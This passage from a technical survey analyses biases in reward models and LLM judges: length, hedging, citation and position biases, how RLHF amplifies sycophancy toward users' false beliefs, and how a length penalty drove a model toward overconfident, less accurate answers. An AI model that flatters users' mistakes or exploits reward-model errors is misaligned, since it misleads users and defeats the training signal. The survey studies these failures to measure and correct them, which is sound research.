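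All five models were biased, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did little better than chance when the solutions were of similar length and much better when the correct one was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, preferring the short wrong one. In the formula, $c$ is positive for the older model and negative for these newer ones. Weights from one of these newer models could therefore favour pairs with short winners.

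Wang and colleagues used the same published DeBERTa model to compute weights for their experiments on summaries. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between this model's scores and response length in RewardBench 2. Summaries of Reddit posts vary much less in length than general answers do, so the effect on the weights may have been small, but Wang and colleagues did not test for it.

Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressing uncertainty. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer but not the wrong one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the one without the hedge. A difference model that learned this bias would overestimate the advantage of a confident correct answer over a hedged wrong one, and underestimate the advantage of a hedged correct answer over a confident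 wrong one.

One test measured flattery by taking questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself and adding a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models scored the suggested answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models reached 58%. These errors are less likely than ordinary ones to come from not knowing the answer, because each model had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion.

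The fourth bias is for or against the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of a given language model, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and style. This could matter for the OLMo 3 pairs, because a preference for the style of the model that wrote the winning responses would raise nearly every predicted difference.

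### When flattery grows

A bias in individual scores need not make a trained language model more biased overall. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. They considered prompts in which the user states a false belief, so that a response can either agree with it or correct it. In the exact solution of the RLHF problem, training multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\tau r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number $\tau$ measures how strongly training pursues reward. If a share $p$ of the original responses agree with the user, weak training changes that share by about

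$$\tau\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus the average reward of the correcting ones. With $\tau = 0.2$, $p = 0.4$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, agreement rises by 2.4 percentage points. If $\Delta$ is negative, agreement falls. A language model that almost never agrees with the false belief changes little in either case, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero.

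Under strong training, rare high scores can outweigh the averages. For example, if every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 1% score 10, agreement's average reward is 0.9 higher. With $\tau = 0.2$, agreement becomes more common. With $\tau = 1$, the few high-scoring corrections gain so much probability that agreement nearly disappears.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the average gap to the annotators. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. This average can be negative even if a majority prefers the agreeing response in most pairs. For example, if annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, the average is about −0.1, because the log-odds in the remaining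 tenth are much larger in magnitude.

This result has a close parallel for difference models, which Shapira and colleagues don't discuss. A difference model that predicted log-odds exactly would have an average output of $\Delta$ over the same pairs. If a developer used those outputs as DPO weights with an exponent of 1, the first training step would push the language model towards the response the difference model favoured in each pair, in proportion to the size of the output. Overall, the step would push towards flattery exactly when $\Delta$ is positive. This assumes that every pair affects the language model equally and that the software keeps negative weights.

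Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

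They then had another language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the mistake more common on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less common on the others. The sign of the gap predicted the direction of the change, consistent with the theory.

The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two instructions may have produced responses that differed in style as well as verdict, such as a warmer tone in the agreeing ones, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some of the gap may therefore be a preference for encouraging language. The result also means that the average reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the bias towards flattery applies to particular kinds of question and is not a constant bonus.

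### Training on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases with counterfactual pairs, which are training examples altered to break the link between a feature and the label. They chose training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response, and kept the original winner as the preferred response. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary conversations.

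| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. The other three changes could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same, so the method did not visibly reduce general accuracy.

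Only the losing response in each pair receives the feature, so the reward model learns that the feature is a sign of a bad answer, when it should learn that the feature doesn't matter. Training pushes $c$ down, and nothing stops it from going below zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results for lists and flattery to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

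A difference model allows a more direct approach, which these studies did not try. Developers could extend the duplication penalty of Wang and colleagues to padded copies, so that the output also has to be zero when one response only adds words to the other. This would train the model towards ignoring length without teaching it to prefer short answers. It would require a rewriting model that can add words without adding or removing anything of value.

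### Subtracting the effect of length

If developers know the coefficient $c$, they can correct the prediction by subtracting $c$ times the difference in length. In the opening example, subtracting 0.3 per 100 words turns both 1.3 and −0.5 back into 0.4. But if they overestimate the coefficient as 0.5, the corrected predictions become −0.2 for the pair with the longer winner and 1.0 for the pair with the shorter one. The bias has changed direction, much as it did in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

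Developers can easily get the coefficient wrong if they estimate it from responses to different prompts. Suppose every answer to one prompt has about 100 words and scores 0, and every answer to another has about 500 words and scores 2. Across the two prompts, the score rises by 0.5 per 100 words. But this gap may come entirely from the offset $b(x)$, which cancels in a predicted difference, and length may have no effect among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.5 per 100 words would then introduce a bias against long answers.

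Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates the effect of length on reward and subtracts it. Across all the responses to a set of AlpacaEval prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of those four the correlation was further from zero than before the correction. The second measurement is the relevant one because a predicted difference always compares responses to the same prompt.

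Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model's internal representations. They average its representations of padded solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. They remove the part of each response's representation along this direction before the final layer computes the score. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

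The same method worked for hedging but failed for flattery, because making a reward model less likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion also made it less likely to agree with a right one. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with information the model needs. A difference model ends in the same kind of linear layer, so the method should carry over in principle. Developers would have to find the direction for length from pairs in which one response is longer, and none of these studies tested whether a single direction is enough.

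### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Spurious features often occur together, so removing one bias can expose another that it had been offsetting. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 per 100 words and subtracts 0.05 for an expression of doubt. If expressing doubt takes 20 words, the added length earns 0.06, and the hedged answer scores 0.01 higher than the same answer without the hedge. After a perfect correction for length, the hedged answer scores 0.05 lower. A language model trained on the corrected reward would learn to sound more certain, even though the penalty for doubt hasn't changed.

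Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To look for it, they used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the strong reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to be biased against hedging. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token of the response. They repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | Without strong penalty | With strongest penalty |
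|---|---|---|
| Average length of responses | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident while getting many more trivia questions wrong. Its stated confidence also predicted less well whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have seen no problem. Training without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

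The mechanism is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation moving from length to confidence. But shorter answers leave less room to work towards the right answer, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model had no bias against doubt. One could separate these explanations by applying the same penalty with a reward model that scores hedged and confident answers alike. Agreement with users' mistakes did not change significantly, so the side effect did not extend to every known bias.

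Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out such side effects. They constructed four cases that share a reward model, a correction and test data, and differ only in the language model at the start of training. Any score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true value of each response. But the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds while strengthening a second bias in the second, strengthens that bias without any gain in value in the third, and makes the responses worse in the fourth. The outcome depends on which responses the trained model writes, and the test data need not contain them.

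A survey of 30 published works on reducing reward-model biases found none that reported enough to show that a correction had worked without side effects. It recommends using the corrected reward to train, or select responses from, at least two different language models, then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting responses as well as their quality.

Weighted DPO may be less vulnerable to reward-model biases than reinforcement learning, because the difference model never scores the language model's new responses. Training therefore can't reward new responses for exploiting the difference model's errors, and a bias can only change how much each pair already in the dataset counts. But the weights still affect what the language model writes after training. A developer who corrects the predicted differences for length would therefore need to compare new responses from language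 models trained with the corrected weights, the original weights and no weights, using a judge that supplied neither the labels nor the weights.

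## Biases that arise when two responses are read together

Reading two responses together can help a model detect an error. Suppose two biographies of the same person give different birth years, 1867 and 1876. A reward model that scores each biography alone may miss the error, while a model that reads both can use the discrepancy to detect it. But reading both also makes differences in length and confidence of tone more obvious, and a model can base its choice on those differences without checking the year.

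Most of the evidence on which effect is stronger comes from language models prompted to act as judges, not from difference models. A judge can read both responses together and pick the better one, or it can score each response in a separate run, and the response with the higher score is preferred.

### Ordinary pairs and deceptive pairs

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tried both methods on 358 ordinary pairs of chat responses from RewardBench and 319 deceptive pairs from LLMBar. In each deceptive pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

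| Judge | Ordinary, scored separately | Ordinary, read together | Deceptive, scored separately | Deceptive, read together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 88.5% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges did better on ordinary pairs when they read both responses together, but worse on deceptive pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than random guessing on the deceptive pairs. The drop was smaller for judges that were better at scoring responses separately, and GPT-4o's drop of 1.9 points could be due to chance. Current judges are much stronger than these four, so their drop may be small.

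In one deceptive pair, both responses reply to a request for an example of artificial intelligence. The first lists many applications, while the second follows the request and describes one robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two, it chose the list for its breadth.

The judges often identified the flaw in a response but gave it too little weight and chose that response anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the chosen response.

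The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response in a separate run, then read both responses with both analyses and decide. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judge read both responses together and only wrote separate comments on them, accuracy rose to only 37.6% and 68.7%, so the gain came mainly from reading the responses separately. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about three points and barely changed that of the other two judges.

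### Rewrites that change only the tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which response in each MT-Bench pair a judge preferred. They then had another language model add a spurious feature to the losing response by making it sound more assertive, more complex or more agreeable, with instructions not to change the facts. Four open judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. Position bias is an unlikely explanation because the researchers combined verdicts from both orders.

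A switch isn't necessarily a mistake, since a better tone can improve an answer. A second experiment avoided this problem by using formatting rules that a program can check, and the judges were told to consider only those rules. When a response that broke one or two of its three rules was made more assertive, judges that read both responses picked the right one much less often. Judges that scored each response separately stayed about as accurate as before.

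The same experiment included pairs in which both responses followed every rule. Judges gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons exaggerate small gaps and are poorly suited to data with weak preferences. But separate scoring used a scale from 1 to 7, and a response that follows every rule should get a 7 whatever its tone. Separate scoring may therefore seem more robust partly because it misses small differences.

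*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a small study of 29 questions. Two judges each compared every pair of answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for the first judge and 0.36 for the second. Yet on the median question, the first judge repeated its most common outcome in 96% of comparisons, and the second in 94%. A difference model trained on verdicts with a 96% majority would predict log-odds of about 3.2 for two answers with nearly equal scores. However, the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so here too the scale may have been too compressed to show a real difference.

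### Preferences about citations

Citations are another feature that a judge can compare at a glance. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, using labels from researchers and verdicts from four AI judges. With response length and the amount of unique content held constant, when an answer's advantage in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation, people became 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the AI judges 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely.

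Skywork-Critic-70B, the judge trained specially for the task, had almost no preference for longer answers, but it penalized citations heavily. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points when people judged. For an evenly matched pair, a 12.8-point drop lowers the log-odds by about 0.5, enough to create a noticeable preference.

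The study did not have the answers scored separately, so it can't show that reading them together caused these preferences. People's choices may also be noisier than the AI judges', which would make the effect of every feature look smaller. Consistent with this explanation, the AI judges also reacted more strongly than people to unique content. But noise alone wouldn't explain why Skywork had such a strong preference about the number of citations while two other judges showed no clear preference.

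### How often swapping changes the verdict

To measure position bias, researchers swap the two responses and count how often the preferred response changes. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, first checked that the order caused these changes. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

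*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on expert labels to compare the look of two videos. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to tell a correct mathematical proof from an incorrect one in 250 pairs, most of them checked with the proof software Lean.

| Model | Material | Verdicts that changed after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Four general language models, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | JudgeBench | 31–50% |
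| The same four models | MT-Bench | 17–38% |
| AesRM, verdict only | Videos | 16% |
| AesRM, with written reasoning | Videos | 21% |
| UniRM, an earlier reward model | Videos | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proofs | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Proofs | 86% |

On a second set of videos, each of the three video models changed between 10% and 11% of its verdicts, so the rate depends on the pairs as well as the model.

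The prover model almost always chose whichever proof came first. It picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof was first and 9.8% when it was second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.0% and 69.7%. Its average was 77.4%, compared with 70.1% when it scored the proofs separately. Ulusan and colleagues report a lower figure for direct comparison, 59.8%, because they count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The average is a fairer measure of whether comparison helps find errors, but it is still not fully comparable with the result for separate scoring, where ties count as errors.

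Some judges favour the second response. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test on summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those times it chose the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position in both orders 106 times, and 68 of those times it chose the second. A correction for position bias therefore has to be specific to the model.

### Why close pairs suffer most

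A difference model's output allows a finer measurement than a count of changed verdicts. As before, let $g$ be the predicted difference after averaging over both orders, and let $b$ be the bonus for coming first. Then

$$f(A,B) = g + b, \qquad f(B,A) = -g + b,$$

so half the sum of the two outputs equals $b$. The preferred response changes with the order exactly when the bonus is larger than the difference, that is, when $|b| > |g|$. The table shows the predicted difference in favour of $A$ when the bonus is 0.5.

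| Difference without the bonus | $A$ shown first | $A$ shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

For the clearest pair, the order of the responses changes the predicted strength by less than a third. For the pair with a difference of 1, it changes the strength by a factor of three, and for the near tie it reverses the winner. A true tie gets a prediction of size 0.5 in either order, so a developer who used the size of the output as a pair weight would give ties a weight of 0.5 instead of zero.

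Experiments with judges fit this pattern. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping the order of two responses often changed GPT-4's verdict when their scores differed by one point or less, but rarely when they differed by three or more. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 judges on more than 150,000 evaluations and found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the responses and only weakly on length.

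A verdict that changes when two responses are swapped doesn't prove that they are close in value, though. In the proof pairs, one proof was right and the other wrong, yet swapping them changed more than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts. In Xing's terms, these pairs were hard to judge because the difference between the proofs was hidden, rather than because the proofs were close in value.

A small output is also an imperfect sign that the order mattered. Shaik and colleagues took the gap between a judge's raw outputs for the two possible verdicts, which is a signed number much like a predicted difference. They tested how well it predicted whether swapping the responses would change the verdict. The ROC-AUC was 0.74 for the best of the four judges and 0.52, barely better than guessing, for the worst. These judges wrote a short argument before the verdict, which may have made the final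 gap large even for pairs that were hard to judge. A difference model writes no argument, so its output might predict order effects better.

For judges that give a numerical preference, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the average error between the two response orders, both plain and squared. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Leaving out the judge's written reasoning always lowered the squared error, even where it raised the plain error, so it reduced the number of large errors.

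### Training against position bias

Training a model to compare responses doesn't reliably remove position bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a trained reward model, RRM-7B, that scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same test of instruction following, depending on the order of the responses. More data can help. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that two judges became steadily more consistent as training went on. Rewarding consistency directly may help more. In *ConsistRM* (2026), this improved consistency by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

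In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the bias while training a model to compare two pieces of creative writing and score each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the first training examples, scored the first piece higher about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the examples where Claude had ranked the pair correctly in both orders, but the new model initially favoured the second piece. Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders then brought the rate at which it preferred the first piece close to 50% on average.

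The share still varied from batch to batch, so the researchers weighted correct verdicts according to the balance in each batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first piece, a correct verdict for a first piece counts 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for a second piece counts 1.2 times as much. This visibly reduced the variation. But an average of 50% doesn't show that the order has no effect, because a model biased towards the first piece in half the pairs and towards the second in the other half would have the same average. Swapping the order within individual pairs would reveal such a bias.

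The experiment also offers some support for reading responses together. A language model trained with these comparisons wrote texts 31% shorter than one trained with a reward model that scored each text alone, and added far less praise of its own work. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the comparisons may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Which findings apply to difference models

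The arithmetic of close pairs applies to any difference model whose output depends on the order. Some position bias is likely, since it appears in both trained and prompted models. The reverse penalty of Wang and colleagues directly penalizes this bias, but how much remains needs to be tested. It would be enough to run the model in both orders on new pairs and report the average sizes of $b$ and $g$. The general preference model has no position bias because it reads each response separately.

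It is less certain that reading responses together makes a difference model rely more on surface contrasts. A difference model learns from thousands of labels which contrasts predict a human choice, while a prompted judge receives no training on those labels. Jeong and colleagues did test one model trained as a judge, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2. On deceptive pairs, it was right 48.9% of the time when it scored the responses separately and 39.2% when it read them together. But Prometheus 2 gives its verdict in text and was not trained on pairs like these.

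Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, study a setup closer to a difference model. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from a judge's internal representations, much as a difference model's last layer does. On the deceptive LLMBar pairs, the verdicts of 50 judges averaged 45.6% accuracy even after combining both orders, while the probes averaged 84.6%. However, always picking the shorter response scores 79.9% on these pairs, and the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

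The judges' representations thus contained useful information that their verdicts did not reflect, and training recovered it. But the probes probably also learned that the shorter response usually wins, which is true of this benchmark but not in general. A difference model trained on similar pairs could learn the same bias. On Anthropic's dialogues, the probes reached only 55.5%, below the 58.2% of the judges' combined verdicts, so training the last layer alone does not always help. Wang and colleagues trained their whole network and did much better on these dialogues, so a probe is an imperfect substitute for a difference model.

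A direct test would train a difference model and a reward model from the same starting model on the same labels, then apply the rewrites of Tripathi and colleagues to the losing responses. The test should record how far each prediction moves, as a share of that model's typical output, and not only whether the predicted winner changes. A rewrite that cuts a predicted difference from 3 to 1 leaves the winner the same but removes two thirds of the pair's weight. The test should also include pairs of different but equally good responses, which the duplication penalty does not cover.

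## Testing predictions against the strength of human preferences

A difference model can pick the better response in every pair and still be wrong about how much better it is. The table shows five pairs with made-up human grades, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". A minus sign means the second response is better. Two models, P and Q, predict the differences.

| Pair | Human grade | Model P | Model Q |
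|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In all five pairs, both models choose the response that people preferred. The only difference is that Q swaps P's predictions for pairs 1 and 3. If the predictions were used as pair weights, pair 1 would count nearly three times as much as pair 3 under P, in line with the human grades, and the reverse would hold under Q.

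| Agreement with the human grades | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Pearson Distance Correlation | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Accuracy depends only on the signs of the predictions, so it does not distinguish the models. The Pearson correlation does, but Q's score is still high because its signs are right. A model that output only the correct sign, 1 or −1, would score 0.91, more than Q. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since positive predictions always rank above negative ones.

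The last measure compares only sizes. The human grades have sizes of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 3, with an average of 2, and Q's predictions have an average size of 1. For each pair, we multiply the two deviations from these averages. The products are −0.5, 0, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to zero, so Q's sizes have no linear relationship with the human ones.

### Tests that measure something else

Researchers still compare recent reward models mainly by how often they pick the better of two responses. *RightDiff* reports this accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which is harder. It also examines whether the model identifies the differences that people relied on when they judged HelpSteer3 pairs. This checks the reasons for a judgment but not the strength of the preference.

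Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can lead to different results in training. Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents for simulated control tasks, using either a Bradley–Terry reward model or one trained with ResponseRank, which also learns from the order of preference strengths. In the noisiest version of a driving task, the Bradley–Terry model was 71.2% accurate and the ResponseRank model 71.4%, but the agents' final rewards were 11.2 with Bradley–Terry and 12.4 with ResponseRank. In the noisiest version of a walking task, the reward models were also about equally accurate, but the agent trained with ResponseRank did worse. The walking result is very uncertain because there were only five runs per setting.

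Win rates measure the trained language model, so they depend on many things besides the quality of the predicted differences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained one language model against an English reward model and another against a multilingual one. The multilingual reward model was more accurate on RM-Bench, at 82.4% compared with 79.9%, but the language model trained against it scored 69.8 on Arena-Hard, while the other scored 87.0. The English reward model also favoured long answers more, so a judge with the same bias could explain part of that gap. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment with AI-written comparisons, the method with the highest win rate barely improved the correlation with reference strengths.

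Calibration comes closer to measuring strength, because it uses the size of the prediction. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, using the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction. They fitted a logistic curve to turn the gap between two scores into a probability, and tested it on RM-Bench. On average, the probabilities differed from the accuracy by 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. When they kept only predictions with a gap above 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy rose to 87%.

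The gap is therefore a good guide to whether this model has picked the right response. But the RM-Bench labels only record which response in each pair is correct, not how serious the error in the other one is. As with the spelling and medical corrections, a model can rightly be equally confident about two errors of very different importance. A model that was right in 78% of pairs and gave a probability of 78% every time would have no calibration error, even though the size of its gap never varied.

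### The Pearson Distance Correlation

Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to measure how well a model has learned the sizes of differences, separately from their direction. Let $u$ be the true value of an item and $\hat u$ the predicted value, and draw two items $X$ and $X'$ independently from the data. Then

$$\text{PDC} = \operatorname{Corr}\big(\,|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\,\big),$$

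where $\operatorname{Corr}$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation. For a difference model, the size of its output, $|f(x,A,B)|$, takes the place of the second term. A PDC of 1 means that predicted sizes rise in a straight line with true sizes, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive number changes nothing, so a tester can compare log-odds with grades or sums of money without converting the units.

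To compare the PDC with calibration error, the researchers took perfect predictions for 1,000 artificial items and corrupted them in two ways. The PDC stayed at its maximum when they reversed the signs of some predicted differences, but fell to about zero when they shuffled all the sizes. Calibration error got worse in both cases, so a poor calibration score could mean wrong directions, wrong sizes or both. Calibration error also changed when they doubled all the values, even though doubling leaves the relative strengths the same.

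The PDC doesn't depend on signs, so a model that reversed all five of P's predictions would still score 0.99, even though its accuracy would be zero. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore intend it as a supplement to accuracy. An alternative is to order every pair so that the response people preferred comes first, then use the ordinary Pearson correlation. This gives the same result as the PDC for P and Q, but when a model picks the wrong response, its prediction is negative and lowers the score.

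Adding a constant to every predicted size also leaves the PDC unchanged. If the true sizes are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 3, 4 and 5 get a perfect score, but as pair weights they would make the strongest preference count 1.7 times as much as the weakest instead of three times. A reward model with smooth scores can hardly make this error, since the difference between its scores for nearly identical responses has to be close to zero. A pair-reading model's output for such responses may not be close to zero, so a test should also report its average output for pairs that people judged to be equal.

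The biggest practical obstacle is that the formula requires true values. Kaufmann and colleagues had these values when they tested ResponseRank on artificial data. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Simulated choices | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random errors of equal size | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
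| Psychological model of decisions | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The Bradley–Terry column matters most for difference models because it shows that a model can learn something about the strength of a preference from binary labels alone. In the first row, the better item always won, so how often it was chosen gave no information about strength. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this learning partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which tend to give similar values to similar items.

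A PDC of 0.53 means that the predictions explain about 28% of the variation in the true sizes. The simulations were favourable to the model because each item was a list of 20 numbers, its value was a learnable function of those numbers, and no spurious feature affected the choices. People judging real text, by contrast, miss hidden errors and favour certain styles.

For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a very large dataset and treating its scores as the true values when testing models trained on less data. This could show how efficiently a method uses its data. But the reference scores would be estimates of log-odds, and they would include any bias towards length in the labels, so a difference model would get credit for reproducing that bias. In their own experiments with language, they measured accuracy, not the PDC.

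### Willingness to pay as a yardstick

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains human judgements that could be used to test predictions. It covers more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, ranked the two responses and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. Whitfill and Slocum report that this took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response.

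Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, so we can't tell from the dataset how much another person's sum would have differed. Some labels are sums of money, while others are values relative to a reference improvement, which the researchers set at 1. They tried both methods and included both kinds of label to make the dataset larger.

In the first of three checks of the labels, Whitfill and Slocum plotted the distribution of the rescaled values and found that it was more peaked than a logistic curve, with thinner tails. The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model describes judges' errors on a given pair, not how true differences vary across pairs, so this shape is not evidence against the model, although Whitfill and Slocum count it as such.

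Second, they drew one pair at random from the high-value pairs and one from the low-value pairs. The low-value pair, at 0.13, contained two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", one more formal than the other. The high-value pair, at 6.34, contained a full answer about data structures and the text "#NAME?". The difference in strength is plausible, but "#NAME?" is a spreadsheet error message, so the original response was probably lost in processing.

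The third check directly tests predicted strength. The researchers trained one language model with ordinary DPO and another with a version they call cardinal DPO. The loss in cardinal DPO is $(u-w)^2$, where $u$ is the implicit reward gap for a pair and $w$ is the pair's stated value. On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO had a 55.92% lower average squared error between the implicit gap and the stated value than ordinary DPO.

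Some, and perhaps most, of this improvement could come from a difference of scale. Cardinal DPO minimises the same squared error that the test measures, so it learns how large its outputs should be, whereas ordinary DPO isn't trained on the stated values. For training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled these values to have the same standard deviation as the gaps from Bradley–Terry models. They don't say whether they used the rescaled values in the error comparison, or mention adjusting ordinary DPO's outputs.

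Equal standard deviations would not make the comparison fair in any case. Suppose that the labels and predictions both average zero, that the labels have a standard deviation of 1 and the predictions one of $s$, and that their correlation is $\rho$. The average squared error is then

$$s^2 + 1 - 2s\rho,$$

which is lowest when $s = \rho$. The table shows how much rescaling alone would reduce the error if the correlation were 0.3.

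| Standard deviation of predictions | Squared error | After the best rescaling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 35% |
| 1.4 | 2.12 | 0.91 | 57% |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.91 | 76% |

If ordinary DPO's gaps varied 1.4 times as much as the labels, shrinking them would be enough to produce the whole reported improvement, without any better information about strength. A fair comparison would multiply each model's outputs by a constant fitted on separate pairs, or report their correlation with the labels.

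### From stated values to better models

The best evidence that the stated values contain useful information comes from a much simpler experiment. Whitfill and Slocum took two models that gave different responses to only three prompts. A labeller stated a preference and a value for each prompt, then said which model was better overall. Each training method could produce any mixture of the two models. In effect, ordinary DPO favoured the model whose responses were preferred on more prompts, while cardinal DPO favoured the model with the larger total value.

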